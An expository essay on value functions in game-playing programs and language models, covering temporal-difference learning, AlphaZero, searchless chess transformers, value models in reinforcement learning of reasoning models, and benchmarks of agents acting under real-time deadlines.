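In a game where a win earns 1 and a loss 0, a value function, V, estimates the chance of winning. The simplest way to learn one is to play to the end, then move the estimate for every position towards the result. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton set out in 1988, doesn't wait for the end. After each move, the program updates its estimate for the position it has just left:

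new V(s) = V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the old position, s′ is the new one, and r is any reward received in moving between them. The learning rate, α, sets how far the estimate moves, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The part in square brackets is the prediction error, which is positive when things turn out better than expected.

Suppose a program passes through position A and then position B in each of two games. It wins the first but loses the second after blundering at B. The estimates for both positions start at 0.5, α is 0.5 and γ is 1.

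| Moment | Temporal difference: A | Temporal difference: B | Final results only: A | Final results only: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After winning the first game | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| On reaching B in the second game | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| After losing the second game | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

With temporal-difference learning, A's estimate rises during the second game, as soon as the program reaches a position it now rates highly. The blunder then lowers only B's estimate. Training on final results lowers A's as well, although the mistake came later. If the program keeps losing from B, A's estimate will also fall in later games. The method learns from every move, but it also passes on errors in its estimates.

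### A value estimate inside a search

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Go had been especially hard for programmers because, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes, nobody had found good heuristics for it. AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and produces two things: a value, and a probability for each move that indicates how promising it looks. The program uses both in a search:

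1. Starting from the current position, follow a line of moves. Prefer moves that have led to good values so far, and promising moves that the search has seldom tried.
2. At the first new position, use the network's value instead of playing the game out.
3. Add that value to the running average of every move on the line, reversing it for the opponent's moves.
4. Repeat many times, then play the move that the search tried most often.

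AlphaZero's training then moves the network's values towards the final results of the games, without using temporal differences. It also moves the network's move probabilities towards how often the search tried each move. The network learns to produce in one step roughly what the search took hundreds of steps to find, and the next search starts from this better network.

The learned estimates let AlphaZero examine far fewer positions than a conventional program. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it evaluated 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs, evaluated 70 million.

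AlphaZero still needed search to reach its full strength. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) measured its Elo rating with and without search. On the Elo scale, a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%. AlphaZero was rated 1992 when it picked the move with the best value, and 2470 when it ran 400 simulations a move. Longer searches bring diminishing gains. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), another network's rating rose from 1658 without search to 3251 with 100,000 searches a move, but the last tenfold increase added only 137 points.

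### Storing a search engine's judgement in a network

Ruoss and colleagues wanted to know how well a network could play chess without search. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, spending 0.05 seconds on each move. This gave them 15.3 billion estimates from about 530 million positions.

They then trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict those values from the position and the move. The largest had 270 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The network predicts which of 128 narrow ranges the chance of winning falls into, and training gives partial credit for nearby ranges. *Stop Regressing* (2024) found that this partial credit was enough to close the gap with AlphaZero's search on chess puzzles. To choose a move, the program rates every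 legal move with the network, without generating any of the opponent's replies, and plays the one with the highest expected value.

| Program | Searches during play? | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value estimate only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 0.05 seconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

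The transformer solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero did with search, but it was about 400 Elo points weaker than the version of Stockfish used to train it. It could not have memorised most of the answers, because only 1.3% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data.

In fast games against people on Lichess, the transformer reached a rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues called grandmaster level. Against other programs on the same site, it reached only 2299. People often resign lost games, whereas programs play on and punish mistakes more reliably. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, consider the grandmaster label too strong because online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested these networks in slow games.

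The transformer plays without search, but it learned from Stockfish's search-based evaluations, which would have taken a single process about 8,864 days, or 24 years. The network chooses a move in about 0.06 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for Stockfish at the setting used to generate the training data. At that rate, it would have to play about 520 million moves to save as much time as Stockfish spent on the training data, even ignoring the time needed to train the network. Doing this much computation in advance makes sense for an agent that has plenty of time to prepare and very little time to act.

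### Where the lack of search shows

The transformer sees only the current position, so it can't tell when a move would make a position occur for the third time and draw the game. Ruoss and colleagues added a rule that assigns such moves a 50% chance of winning, but the program still could not plan ahead to avoid being forced into a repetition.

The program also had trouble finishing games from winning positions. Stockfish's training values gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or thirty. In one game, the smallest transformer could have forced mate in three but chose a move that led to mate in five. That one choice was harmless, but the program might switch plans again at each move until it drew or even lost. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by letting Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them seemed certain to win. The published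 ratings were therefore achieved with a little help from search.

This resembles Damasio's description of Elliot's "decision-making landscape" as flat, although the program always moves without delay. When every option has the same value, the value function can't guide the choice, and the agent needs another rule, such as taking the quickest win.

When the transformer lost to other programs, it was usually because of a single tactical mistake. In one game, it took a pawn with its bishop, and its opponent trapped the bishop by advancing another pawn. A search two moves deep should have found that reply. In another game, it gave up a rook for a knight because it evaluated its position as winning, then reversed that evaluation one move later.

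A stored judgement is also less reliable in unfamiliar situations. The smallest transformer's rating against other programs fell from 2054 in ordinary chess to 1539 in Fischer random chess, which has almost the same rules but shuffles the pieces' starting order.

### How far later networks have replaced search

Ruoss and colleagues' network has since been superseded. *Chessformer* (2026), by Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, describes a network that reaches 2374 on the same scale with about one fifty-sixth of the computation per move. A single pass through this network gives a probability for each move, so it doesn't have to rate the moves one by one. When it instead compares the values of all legal moves, its rating rises to 2466. This network also learned from search, because it was trained on games in which an earlier network examined 600 positions before each move.

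Miłosz and colleagues tested the same network on forced checkmates of different lengths. It solved 99.9% of mates in one, 92.6% of mates in three and 58.0% of mates in five. The drop must come mainly from the difficulty of choosing the right move when mate is further away. Longer mates also require more correct moves, but a network that was right 99.9% of the time at each move would still solve more than 99% of mates in five.

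They then trained the network further with temporal-difference learning, having it play itself without search. It solved 81% of mates in four, up from 77%, but its rating rose by at most 17 points. Another version trained only on puzzles solved 3 percentage points more of them but lost about 258 rating points. Puzzle scores are therefore a poor measure of playing strength, which makes the transformer's near-tie with AlphaZero less impressive.

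A learned estimate can sometimes judge a position better than a long search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game in which the weaker side built a fortress, a defence the stronger side cannot break. The paper's network put the probability of a draw at 76%. Stockfish, after searching 11 billion positions, still evaluated its own position as clearly winning, and its evaluation showed a large advantage for more than 100 moves. No search could reach the end of such a game, but the network could judge the position by recognising its type.

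The strongest programs combine learned evaluation with search. Monroe and colleagues' network added more than 100 points to the rating of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero that still searches, and this version beat Stockfish in several online tournaments. The two methods also overlap. Erik Jenner and colleagues reported in 2024 that one of Leela's networks represents future moves internally while it evaluates a position, so some of what looks like quick judgement may be a short, fixed amount of looking ahead.

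### Sutskever's comparison with emotion

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever recalled reading about a man who lost all emotion after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Patel suggested that the man had lost something like a value function. Sutskever agreed that the closest match in machine learning was "some kind of a value function thing", and added that evolution may have built emotions into the way people value things.

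He was less certain what this implies for AI. Language models might or might not pick up something equivalent from the huge amount of human writing they learn from. But he noted that value functions played little part in how companies then trained models to reason.

The patient he described is a simplified version of Damasio's cases. Critics of the interview doubted that the man had lost all emotion and that the damage had spared his reasoning, and published research supports both doubts for many patients with this kind of damage. The case therefore can't establish that emotion is what a value function would have to replace.

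Sutskever gave a better example later in the interview. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, without anyone scoring each turn of the wheel, because they can sense at once how well the drive is going. In temporal-difference learning, a value function provides this immediate sense of progress.

### One score for thousands of steps

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers a mathematics problem. The simplest way to train it is to grade the answer and apply the grade to everything the model wrote. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a method of this kind called GRPO. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and each answer's score is

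(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer then scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes every token in a right answer more likely and every token in a wrong one less likely.

Suppose that one of the wrong answers starts with an excellent idea and fails because of an arithmetic slip. GRPO discourages the idea as much as the slip. A value model, which is a second network that estimates the chance of success from an unfinished answer, could separate them:

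| Point in the answer | Estimated chance of success | Credit for the step just taken |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | |
| After the good idea | 0.60 | +0.35 |
| After the slip | 0.10 | −0.50 |
| Wrong final answer | 0 | −0.10 |

The credits add up to −0.25, which is the final result minus the starting estimate. The value model changes only how the credit is divided among the steps. GRPO can also reinforce the good idea, because the idea will appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones, but it may need many more answers to do so.

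DeepSeek gave two main reasons for leaving out the value model. A value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. Its task is also hard, because a reasoning model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so an unfinished answer may reveal little about the final one.

DeepSeek compared GRPO with PPO, a standard method that uses a value model, by training a smaller model on mathematics problems. PPO did much worse at its usual setting but nearly matched GRPO after tuning. With the tuned setting, PPO scores each step by subtracting the value model's estimate at that step from the final result, and ignores the estimates for later steps. PPO worked best when it relied least on the value model, which suggests that the estimates were poor. DeepSeek also tried to guide a search with a value model, as AlphaZero does. *Modeling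 Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the language model could not keep improving this way because the value model was too hard to train.

Training on final scores still worked very well. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained purely by reinforcement learning, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

When Patel raised DeepSeek's second objection, Sutskever replied that it showed a "lack of faith in deep learning", and predicted that value functions would become useful. But he added that whatever a value function makes possible, "you can do without, just more slowly". He thought a more basic problem was that models generalise much worse than people do.

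The qualification also weakens the comparison with the patient. In language-model training, a value model mainly helps the other network to learn. Once trained, that network can act without the value model, just as Monroe and colleagues' chess network can choose a move in one pass without comparing values. The patient had trouble at the time of choosing, often over trivial choices. A model trained without a value function may have learned more slowly, but there is no reason to expect it to be indecisive.

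A company can make up for learning "more slowly" by using more computers, but an agent that is already acting may run out of time if it needs a value estimate to choose within ten seconds and doesn't have one.

### Value models for language models since R1

Researchers have returned to value models during 2026, especially for agents that take many steps before they learn whether they have succeeded. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger value models are more accurate. They trained models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters to predict how often one fixed language model would go on to solve a problem. The errors were about the same at every size and varied a lot between repeated runs.

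They suggest that part of the problem is asking for a number immediately. A network does a fixed amount of computation in one pass, but predicting whether an argument will work out can require a long chain of steps. Their alternative value model writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. Its estimates were more accurate, and it led to better results in mathematics than PPO or methods without a value model.

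Even GPT-5, a much stronger model, predicted success poorly when it had too little information about the model it was evaluating. The value of an unfinished solution depends on which model has to finish it. Likewise, a grandmaster can win from a chess position that a beginner would lose.

A value model that reasons before it scores is deliberating, which takes time. The delay is acceptable in training, but it removes the speed that makes a value function attractive to an agent that must act quickly. Chess networks can learn useful one-step estimates, but Shan and colleagues' results suggest that this isn't possible for every kind of problem.

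Value models are also least reliable for decisions far from the end of a task, where agents need them most. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) studied agents doing simulated household tasks and online shopping, and found that an ordinary value model was little better than chance at picking the better of two actions for these distant decisions. The researchers added a separate prediction of whether the agent would eventually succeed, and gave it weight only when it had proved accurate. Success rates rose by up to 4.1 percentage points.

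Other methods spend more computation on improving the estimates. *FOCUS* (2026) tries several continuations from the points where they should most reduce the value model's errors. It scored 7.2 percentage points above the best competing method on a test of searching for information. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Levine, 2026) gives the value model other attempts at the same task, along with their rewards. The estimates become more accurate with more attempts, and the language model learns faster.

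Researchers have also continued to develop methods without value models. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the credit each step receives using the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, which adds almost no computation. It reports the highest success rates among the methods it compares on similar household and shopping tasks. These results support Sutskever's prediction that value functions would be useful and his view that they aren't indispensable.

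### Byrnes on valence

Recordings from dopamine cells are better evidence than Sutskever's patient that the brain uses something like a value function. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that the firing of these cells in monkeys closely resembles the prediction error in temporal-difference learning. The cells fire more when a reward is unexpected, hardly respond to one the animal has learned to predict, and fire less when a predicted reward fails to arrive.

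Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety and theories of the brain, developed a broader account in a series of essays that began in 2023. He uses "valence" for a signal that the brain attaches to whatever thought is active. If the valence is positive, the person keeps the thought, and acts on it if it is a plan, but if the valence is negative, another thought takes its place. For example, someone might think of going for a run, remember the rain, and decide to stay in without listing the merits of each plan.

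In Byrnes's account, the brain learns to predict valence from experience, guided by innate reactions from older regions such as the brainstem and hypothalamus. For example, the innate pain of a burn teaches a person to be reluctant to touch a particular stove. This refines Sutskever's suggestion, since evolution would have fixed mainly the rewards, such as pain and the taste of sugar, and left each person to learn most of the values.

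Innate rewards can also go out of date. Sutskever's example was hunger, which guides people badly where food is always available. The chess transformer had a similar problem when the pieces started on unfamiliar squares.

The account may explain the patients' indecision, though this is only a conjecture. If every restaurant has a valence close to zero, no plan is good enough to carry out or bad enough to drop, so the patient keeps searching. Byrnes distinguishes valence from pleasure and from emotions such as fear, so on his account a person could lose reliable valence and still feel angry or sad.

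### What a value estimate leaves out

Like emotion, a learned value function is fast, improves with experience, and can distinguish good from bad. Distinguishing good from bad depends on a comparison with the previous estimate, because a 30% chance of winning is bad news for a player who had 60% a moment ago and good news for one who had 10%. Relief and disappointment therefore resemble the prediction error more than the value itself.

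A value function gives a number when the program evaluates a situation, but it does not interrupt anything. Something else has to decide when to evaluate and whether to stop the current task. A designer could have a robot check its estimate every second and stop its task whenever the estimate drops by more than 0.3. Antos and Pfeffer's fear operator responds to much the same kind of drop. The robot's interrupt comes from the monitor and the threshold, which the designer must still choose.

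A value function doesn't prepare the body either. A frightened person's heart speeds up and her muscles tense before she has decided what to do, which saves time if she has to run. In Byrnes's account, one predictor handles valence and others trigger these bodily reactions. A chess program doesn't need such reactions, but a robot might benefit from starting its motors before it has chosen a direction.

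The variety of emotions is the hardest feature to reduce to a number. Fear and anger can be equally unpleasant, but fear usually makes people retreat and anger usually makes them confront someone. A program could handle this particular difference by valuing actions instead of situations. It might give backing away 0.8 and shouting 0.3 when it meets a growling dog, and the reverse when someone jumps the queue. It would choose sensibly in both cases without having two kinds of feeling.

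An ordinary value function takes goals as given, but an emotion also affects what a person notices, what she remembers and which goals matter to her for some time afterwards. Sutskever argued that emotions are fairly simple, and that this makes them useful in a wide range of situations. His critics replied that people underestimate how much emotions differ. Guilt is usually about something a person has done and shame about the kind of person she is, so guilt may lead her to apologise and shame to hide. A single number for how bad she feels would lose this distinction, so an agent that relied on it would have to track the cause some other way.

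## Language models that must act while the clock runs

A chess network can rate a move in one pass, but a language model usually makes its best decisions by writing out its reasoning first. In most tests of these models, such as mathematics problems, nothing changes while the model writes. In a video game or an auction, however, the situation it reasoned about may have changed by the time it acts.

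*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a game of Snake in which the model chose a left turn that was safe when it received the board. The model took 0.82 seconds to answer, but the snake moved every 0.67 seconds, so it went one square further down before turning, and the late turn killed it.

A test with a running clock needs a rule for late answers. In some games a default action replaces the missing one, such as carrying on in the same direction. In other tasks nothing happens and the agent misses its chance. The test also needs a way to turn thinking into time. Actual waiting time depends on the provider's computers, so researchers often count tokens instead:

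delay = tokens generated / tokens per second

A model that generates 64 tokens a second and writes 640 tokens before acting will act on information that is ten seconds old. If it is bidding in an auction that closes eight seconds after it starts writing, even a perfect bid will arrive too late.

### Planning and reacting at the same time

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of three games. In Freeway, the player crosses lanes of traffic and goes back to the start if a car hits it. In Snake, apples appear and soon vanish. In Overcooked, the player makes soup with a partner who follows a script. Each game advances one step for every 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, whether or not the agent has answered. If the answer is late, the player keeps its previous direction in Freeway and Snake and stands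 idle in Overcooked. Each game has three levels of difficulty, and the harder levels have longer crossings in Freeway, more obstacles in Snake and a longer kitchen counter in Overcooked.

The researchers ran two kinds of agent 32 times in each setting and scaled the scores from 0 to 1. The planning agent, which used DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, reasoned without a time limit and then carried out a series of moves. Its average score fell from 0.92 with 32,000 tokens a step to 0.05 with 4,000, because the board had changed by the time it carried out its plans. The reactive agent used DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length, and answered at every step. Time pressure did not affect its score, but harder games did, lowering it from 0.89 in easy games to 0.15 in hard ones.

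A third design, AgileThinker, runs both models at once. The planner reasons continuously, across as many steps as it needs. In the last part of each step, the quick model receives the current board and whatever the planner has written so far, even if it is unfinished. The prompt includes the turn that the planner's reasoning dates from and an instruction to treat that reasoning as a reference the quick model may depart from.

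In one game of Snake, the reactive agent went for the nearest apple and trapped itself three moves later. The planner was still working on a board two steps old, but its partial output already included a prediction that eating this apple would lead to a collision and that there was time to eat later. The quick model in AgileThinker used this output and moved towards a safer apple.

AgileThinker's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 as time pressure rose, and from 0.88 to 0.50 as difficulty rose, but it was not always the best choice. At Snake, the planner alone did better with plenty of time (0.96 against 0.83), and the quick model alone did better with 4,000 tokens a step (0.48 against 0.42). A partial plan helps only if the planner has had time to write something useful. When Wen and colleagues repeated the hard games with a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, the quick agent averaged 0.42 at 4,000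 tokens a step and AgileThinker averaged 0.39.

These games are also slower than "real-time" suggests. DeepSeek's service took about 0.047 seconds per token, so 4,000 tokens took more than three minutes. When the researchers checked their results against an actual clock, they advanced the games once every six minutes, which a person would find slow even for chess. AgileThinker still won all three games.

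When the planner, R1, was cut off at a hard cap, it averaged only 0.01, against 0.39 for the quick model, because it had usually not chosen a move by then. Unlike Protos, the medical program, a reasoning model may have no provisional answer when time runs out. Its unfinished reasoning still contains useful material, and AgileThinker uses a second model to turn that material into an action.

### Auctions, bookings and browser games

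Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, tested 12 models at speeds closer to those of ordinary computer use. Their 50 tasks consist of 30 on imitation websites, such as winning a live auction without bidding over $3,600, and 20 browser games. The model receives at most one screenshot a second and replies with a mouse or keyboard action. If it fails to produce a valid one, the test program substitutes "wait". The researchers used three clocks:

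- The wall clock runs for as long as the model actually takes to answer.
- The paused clock stops while the model thinks.
- The token clock advances one second for every 64 tokens.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest success rate in any wall-clock run, 44%. At its high setting, it completed the same 36% of tasks in all three runs. Success in every run is the better measure for an agent that gets only one chance.

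Many models have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much they think before answering. Tang and colleagues compared low and high effort in six models. With the clock paused, high effort helped all six. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, rose from 42% to 58%, and Claude Opus 5 from 62% to 70%. On the token clock, high effort helped some models and hurt others. Kimi K3 rose from 24% to 36%, while Claude Opus 5 fell from 44% to 30%.

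The researchers call the effect on the wall clock mixed as well, citing a single run in which Gemini 3.1 Flash Live rose from 6% to 8%. Averaged over three runs, high effort lowered the success rate of all six models, as the last two columns show.

| Model | Paused, low effort | Token clock, low effort | Wall clock, low effort | Wall clock, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60% | 54% | 27% | 25% |
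| Claude Opus 5 | 62% | 44% | 15% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 60% | 24% | 13% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 34% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 16% | 22% | 15% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 22% | 2% | 13% | 11% |

Each task is worth two percentage points in a single run, so the smaller differences mean little on their own. Three models outside this comparison, including GPT-6 Astra, scored about one point higher with high effort. Still, these results provide no evidence that a model gains much from thinking harder while the clock runs.

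The table also separates two sources of delay. Gemini 3.8 Flash loses only 6 points when its tokens take time, and a further 27 when the clock includes everything else, such as processing the screenshot and waiting for the server. Kimi K3 loses most of its points to the time its own tokens take. Its success rate rose from 24% to 58% when the researchers doubled the token clock's rate to 128 tokens a second. GPT-Realtime-2, which OpenAI designed for fast conversation, does badly even when the clock is paused.

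Twenty-seven people who tried the same tasks succeeded in 72.0% of the games, against 31.7% for the best agent. They acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the agents took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds. On the web tasks, GPT-6 Astra did better than people, with a success rate of 52.2% against 7.3%. The researchers suggest that people needed more time to understand unfamiliar rules. But participants could read the instructions for as long as they liked before starting, and the researchers had adjusted the tasks to be feasible for people. The games are the more convincing comparison, because people's low score on the web tasks may mean that the time limits were too tight or that the paid participants were not trying very hard.

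### Dividing a budget between questions

An agent with limited time must often decide which of several problems to spend it on. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions. The model saw every question and its point value at the start, and had one budget of reasoning tokens for the whole exam. It could answer the questions in any order and skip any of them.

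Suppose a model taking a test has 3,000 tokens left. One question is worth 12 points and would take all 3,000, while three others are worth 5 points each and would take 1,000 apiece. A sensible model would answer the three shorter questions, for 15 points. Conitzer and Sandholm's newspaper company faces the same kind of problem, but the model's is harder because it isn't told how many tokens each question will take.

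The seven models mostly worked through the exam questions in order, with a correlation of 0.68 between a question's position and when the model tackled it. They spent fewer tokens on later questions, and this effect grew with the length of the exam, from a correlation of −0.17 with five questions to −0.48 with twenty. Point values hardly mattered, with correlations between 0.00 and 0.11. In twenty-question exams, the five smaller models did serious work on only 40% of the questions.

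To find out whether the models picked suitable questions, the researchers gave them each question separately with a budget of 40,960 tokens. In one set of ten-question exams, 32% of the tokens went to questions that the same model got wrong even with that separate budget. The models' choices overlapped with the questions offering the most points per token no more than random choices would have.

When told to plan their token budget, the models spread their effort over more questions but did not direct it to the valuable ones. When the hardest questions came first and carried the fewest points, the two strongest models still started with them, and scored 16 to 19 points less on average than when the easy, valuable questions came first. Giving every question an equal share of the tokens would have earned 5 points more in the longest exams but slightly fewer in the shortest.

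These models were open-weight and mostly fairly small, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026. A model may also fail to track how many tokens it has used, but that would not explain why it doesn't use the point values printed in the exam.

### Stopping once the answer is ready

Models also have trouble stopping when they reason about a single question. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, recorded where the right answer first appeared in a model's reasoning. In one example it appeared after 500 tokens, and the model wrote another 452 before it finished. More than half of the samples they examined contained substantial reasoning after the right answer had appeared.

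A model that has just reached an answer can't be sure it is right, so some checking is reasonable, as it was for the chess players on Lichess. Calling all such checking waste relies on hindsight. Signals available at the time are better evidence of waste. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including the marker that ends its thinking. Wei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Spinning Wheels*, found that this marker rises in the ranking of likely next tokens as the model completes its first full line of reasoning, often well before the model writes it. Their simplest rule ends the thinking as soon as the marker is among the top five. With a few more rules like this, they cut the number of tokens by more than 30% while keeping accuracy about the same.

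Huang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They followed four lines of reasoning at once and kept those the model gave the highest average probability. On 100 mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, and the average response shrank from 3,419 tokens to 2,609. The search saves no time, because the model must also generate the lines it discards, so they then trained models to produce the shorter reasoning directly. These models therefore contain some information about when to stop, but ordinary generation uses it poorly.

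Users can't reliably stop a model from deliberating either. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, switched off the thinking mode of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and still found visible reasoning in 99.9% of its answers to open-ended questions. Across five models, a strict instruction to give only the answer worked about 40% of the time on such questions and lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points. A low-effort setting may shorten the delay, but designers can't assume that it removes deliberation or that answers will be as good without deliberation.

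### A separate step for choosing computations

One response is to let a separate controller decide what to compute, as MGSS* did with its formula. Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCtrl*, trained a small language model to supervise a larger one. The smaller model reads the larger one's reasoning at paragraph breaks and picks one of four instructions: continue, be brief, skip ahead or conclude. Training rewarded it when the final answer was right and added a bonus for brevity only among right answers, so it gained nothing by stopping early with a wrong one. With the controller, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model became 4.7 percentage points more accurate and wrote 53% less. A 32-billion-parameter model that the controller had not trained with wrote 46% less at about the same accuracy.

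Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, built a much more elaborate controller at Meta for tasks that take hundreds of model calls. It directs "workers", which are models or coding agents that do the actual task, through a repeated cycle:

1. Assess: update a short account of what the work has established so far.
2. Propose: list possible next computations. The controller does not receive the remaining budget at this stage, so that expensive ideas still make the list.
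3. Evaluate: judge which proposal is worth its share of the remaining budget.
4. Dispatch: write the workers' instructions and choose which earlier results they will see, or stop and submit an answer.

If a proof looks sound except for one unchecked step, for example, the controller might have a worker check that step instead of starting a new proof. The third stage estimates the value of a computation by prompting the model to weigh the options, without a formula or a number. The controller's own calls count against the same budget as the workers' calls.

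In ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The system passed 71.5% of the hidden tests with GPT-5.5 and a budget of 1,200 calls, while OpenAI's coding agent Codex passed 58.0%. A simpler controller with the same workers passed 63.7%, and it usually stopped early, after using about 18% of its calls.

The extra deliberation did not improve results on a small budget. With Claude Opus 4.8 and 400 calls, the four-stage controller scored 56.6% and the simple one 62.7%, but at 1,200 calls the four-stage controller led by 67.2% to 65.3%. This is the old regress problem, in which deciding how long to deliberate itself takes deliberation, and here it used a measurable part of the budget. The two controllers also differ in how they store and summarise earlier work, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from evaluating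 the options. The budget also limits calls rather than seconds, and the programs being rebuilt do not change while the controller deliberates. A controller that needs several calls before each action would be too slow to be useful in a fast game.

### Speed, awareness of time or quick judgement

An agent can fail under time pressure because it is slow, because it doesn't adjust to the time it has, or because its quick decisions are bad. The cleanest test of slowness is to change only the clock. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything-RT*, did this with 100 small games, such as typing a code on a keyboard whose keys drift around the screen. GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of the games at normal speed, 57% when they ran 64 times slower, and 75% when they paused for each decision. Raising its reasoning effort from low to very high improved its pass rate at normal speed only from 8% to 9%. Aggarwal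 and Welleck conclude that speed is the main bottleneck for the strongest models. That seems right, since changing only the clock raised the pass rate by 66 percentage points.

Speed matters a great deal when the clock runs, but using a faster model has not solved the problem. Developers now offer decision models, which pick from a list of options without writing out any reasoning. Pan and colleagues compared one of these, Jev, with GPT-6.1-sol in six types of game. Jev takes about half a second per response, while GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six types when the games paused. When the games kept running, Jev averaged 13.51 points out of 100 and GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51. Jev's score was still poor, and none of the 13 models tested averaged more than 16.62.

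Jev also did badly in Realtime-Bench, where it completed only 8% of the tasks in all three runs. That figure is a little unfair because it counts the games as failures, and Jev attempted only the web tasks because it can't process screenshots. It succeeded in 18 of its 90 attempts, or 20%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52% of its web attempts but took about eight times as long over each decision.

Tang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra review 2,326 failed attempts at tasks run in real time and assign each a main cause. In 19% the model being tested thought for too long, in 13% it made the wrong choice between acting and waiting, and in 9% it missed a change on the screen. Most of the rest were either unfinished, some because of slow servers, or failed through ordinary errors such as clicking in the wrong place. The proportions are rough, because Astra was itself one of the models under test and many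 failures have more than one cause.

Three models in the study had no adjustable effort: Jev, OpenAI's decision model and Gemini 3.8 Live. Only 0.7% of their failures came from thinking too long, but 26% came from misjudging whether to act, compared with 13% for other models at low effort and under 10% at high effort. The higher share is partly arithmetic, since removing one kind of failure raises the share of the others. But these models also had low success rates overall, so avoiding long deliberation did not make up for their inadequate quick valuation.

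Poor awareness of time is a separate problem. In a game of Gomoku, where players try to line up five stones, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted that it had ten seconds to move and then spent 12.5 seconds rechecking coordinates. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found that models overestimate how long their own tasks will take by a factor of four to seven, typically predicting minutes for work that takes seconds. These estimates are similar to the time a person would need, which is what a model would learn from human writing.

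A designer can partly make up for this by giving the model a clock. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, a 2026 study of negotiating models, found that they nearly always reached a deal when the limit was a number of turns, which they can count. They did worse when the limit was in seconds, but often improved substantially when they could see how many seconds remained. A visible countdown would not help GPT-6.1-sol in a fast game, however, because it needs 19 seconds to answer and could not respond usefully to a two-second warning.

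For the strongest models tested in October 2026, slowness is the biggest problem. Poor awareness of time makes it worse but is easier to fix. Faster models avoid much of the delay, but the lack of a good learned sense of which action is best holds them back.

### Deliberating before the clock starts

Two of these studies suggest how slow thinking might supply that sense. Aggarwal and Welleck let GPT-6 Astra write and run code during the games. The model was no faster than before, but for the drifting keyboard it wrote a script that located each key by matching images and clicked it within 0.2 seconds. The model's overall pass rate rose from 9% to 31%.

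Pan and colleagues used GPT-6.1-sol as a teacher for Jev. Between games, the teacher studied Jev's failures, went back to saved positions and tried other moves with the game paused. It then wrote short rules, such as releasing the jump button in Mario before jumping again. Jev tried out drafts of the rules at full speed, and the researchers adopted a set only if it raised scores on separate practice tasks. During the final games, Jev played without the teacher.

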